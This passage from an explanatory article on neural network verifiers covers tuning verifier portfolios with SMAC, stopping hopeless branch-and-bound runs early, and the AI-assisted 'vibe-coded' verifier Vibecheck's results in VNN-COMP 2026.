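Some of the variety in a union comes from settings rather than different programs. Spek lists 14 adjustable settings for α,β-CROWN, 24 for nnenum, 25 for VeriNet and 40 for Oval-BaB, such as the order in which nnenum splits neurons. For VNN-COMP, all of these teams except nnenum's changed settings between benchmarks, and α,β-CROWN's team sometimes changed them within one benchmark.

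Automatic configuration is meant to replace this manual work. The program SMAC runs a tool with various settings on some training tasks and fits a model that predicts the running time for untried settings. It then tests the most promising settings, updates the model and repeats these steps until it reaches its time limit. If no single choice of settings suits every task, Hydra can use SMAC to build a portfolio in which several members are the same tool with different settings.

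Running several solver configurations in parallel worked well for verifiers that rely on mixed-integer programming. *Automated machine learning for neural network verification* (König, 2025) describes experiments in which König and his colleagues tuned the commercial solver inside two such tools, MIPVerify and Venus, and ran each tool's resulting configurations as a parallel portfolio. The portfolios solved more tasks within the time limit and ran faster. Spek reports that processor time fell by a factor of between 1.6 and 10.3, but adds that tools of this kind were no longer among the best by 2023.

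Spek's own attempt to tune a portfolio of more modern tools failed. After 24 hours of tuning per data set, the portfolio was slightly worse than the untuned one on MNIST and much worse on CIFAR-10, where the number of unsolved tasks rose from 430 to 808. Almost all 808 involved errors. The tuned CIFAR-10 portfolio consisted of two versions of α,β-CROWN and one of nnenum, and no longer included Oval-BaB, the only tool that had never crashed on these networks.

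The tuning time was short for such slow tasks. Running α,β-CROWN once on all the CIFAR-10 tasks takes 46.7 hours, nearly twice the time available to compare all the settings of all the tools. SMAC therefore had to evaluate each choice on a small sample of tasks, and Spek suspects that it sometimes chose wrongly because the tasks differ so much. Many combinations of settings also don't work. When Spek ran α,β-CROWN with random settings on random MNIST tasks, 30% of the runs stopped with an error. The developers had not documented which settings are compatible, and compatibility can depend on the network.

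König's experiments avoided some of these problems by changing only the solver's settings and not the verifiers' own. That may explain much of the difference between the two outcomes, though nobody has compared the approaches on the same tasks. Konstantin Kaulen and Holger Hoos have since addressed the configuration of α,β-CROWN in a paper for the 2026 Symposium on AI Verification. The organisers of VNN-COMP list less tuning among their ideas for future editions, which would bring the published results closer to what an ordinary user gets.

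### Stopping hopeless runs early

König points out that a parallel portfolio wastes computation in two ways. While the tool that can solve a task is working, the others use resources without contributing, and on some tasks every tool runs until the time limit and fails. A program that detected runs that were going to fail could stop them and use the time elsewhere.

Kaulen, König and Hoos developed such a program for verifiers based on branch and bound, and König includes the work in his thesis. A classifier predicts whether a run will time out, and if so, the program stops it. The classifier uses some features that describe the task before the run and others that describe the run as it progresses. For example, if the number of open subproblems keeps doubling and the bounds barely improve, the search is unlikely to finish in the time left. König reports that the predictions were reliable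 for several leading verifiers and substantially reduced the amount of computation.

In Spek's figures for MNIST, α,β-CROWN failed on 99 of the 2,500 tasks, and each failure took the full 300 seconds. These failures were 4% of the tasks but took $99\times 300=29{,}700$ of the tool's 55,210 seconds, or 54%. Stopping each of these runs after 30 seconds would have saved 26,730 seconds, almost half of the total.

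A fixed limit of 30 seconds would save at least as much time, but it would also stop every run that would have succeeded later. The classifier is useful only if it can distinguish slow runs from those that will fail. Each time it stops a slow run by mistake, the user loses a task that the tool would have solved.

Under a fixed time limit per task, early termination can't raise coverage with one tool, but it can if a second tool uses the time saved. In the MNIST example, another verifier could run for 270 seconds on each of the 99 unsolved tasks without increasing the total time. This is better than splitting the time evenly between the two tools, because the first can keep running whenever it still has a good chance of success.

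### Many methods in one program

Spek suggested in 2023 that developers combine the best existing techniques in a single verifier. Users would then no longer depend on several programs, some of which are not actively maintained, and a method that works well on only a few tasks would be less likely to be overlooked.

The methods in a combined tool can also build on each other's results, whereas a portfolio discards everything its slower members have computed when it stops them. For example, α,β-CROWN speeds up a mixed-integer solver by giving it tight bounds for the neurons, and together the two may solve a task that neither would solve in time alone. The union is therefore an upper limit for any program that chooses among existing tools, but a program that merges their methods may exceed it.

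Vibecheck, the runner-up of 2026, is the most striking example of this approach. Its developers, Wehbe and Bak, call it "vibe-coded" in the account that Ladner and colleagues reproduce, meaning that they described what they wanted and left most of the programming to an AI system. They worked with Claude Code for two months, mostly using the model Claude Opus 4.8. The tool uses established set methods and mixed-integer programming, and it chooses the slopes of its linear bounds in the style of α-CROWN. It splits tasks with its own branch-and-bound solver for GPUs, which the developers describe as "maybe new".

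The same two people were also on the team that built the older verifier nnenum. On the regular track of 2026, Vibecheck solved more than twice as many tasks as nnenum. The additional methods account for only part of the difference, because nnenum ran without a GPU and supports fewer kinds of network. Vibecheck's total also falls within the possible range for the union of the eleven tools ranked below it, so it may have solved as many tasks as all of them together, or more.

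Vibecheck's success does not show which of its methods matter, because the developers' short description in the competition report doesn't compare versions of the tool with and without each component. The GPU solver and the slope optimisation, which resemble α,β-CROWN's methods, may be responsible for most of the solved tasks. If so, Vibecheck would be better evidence for one strong method than for combining many.

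It also doesn't show that anyone could build a leading verifier in two months. Bak has worked on verifiers for years and helps to run VNN-COMP, so he knew which methods to ask for and how to test them. The team could compare against the published code of earlier tools, and most of the benchmarks were familiar. Judging by their names, at least 15 of the 24 benchmarks on the regular track date from 2024 or earlier. But familiarity can't be the whole explanation, because Vibecheck also had the highest score on SoundnessBench, whose competition version is labelled 2026.

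Vibecheck's reliability matters especially because an AI system wrote most of its code. The tool claimed to verify 1,947 properties on the regular track, and no other tool produced a valid counterexample to any of them. That is reassuring, but counterexamples to many of these properties would be hard to find. SoundnessBench is a stricter test because it contains planted counterexamples, and Vibecheck gave no wrong answers on it.
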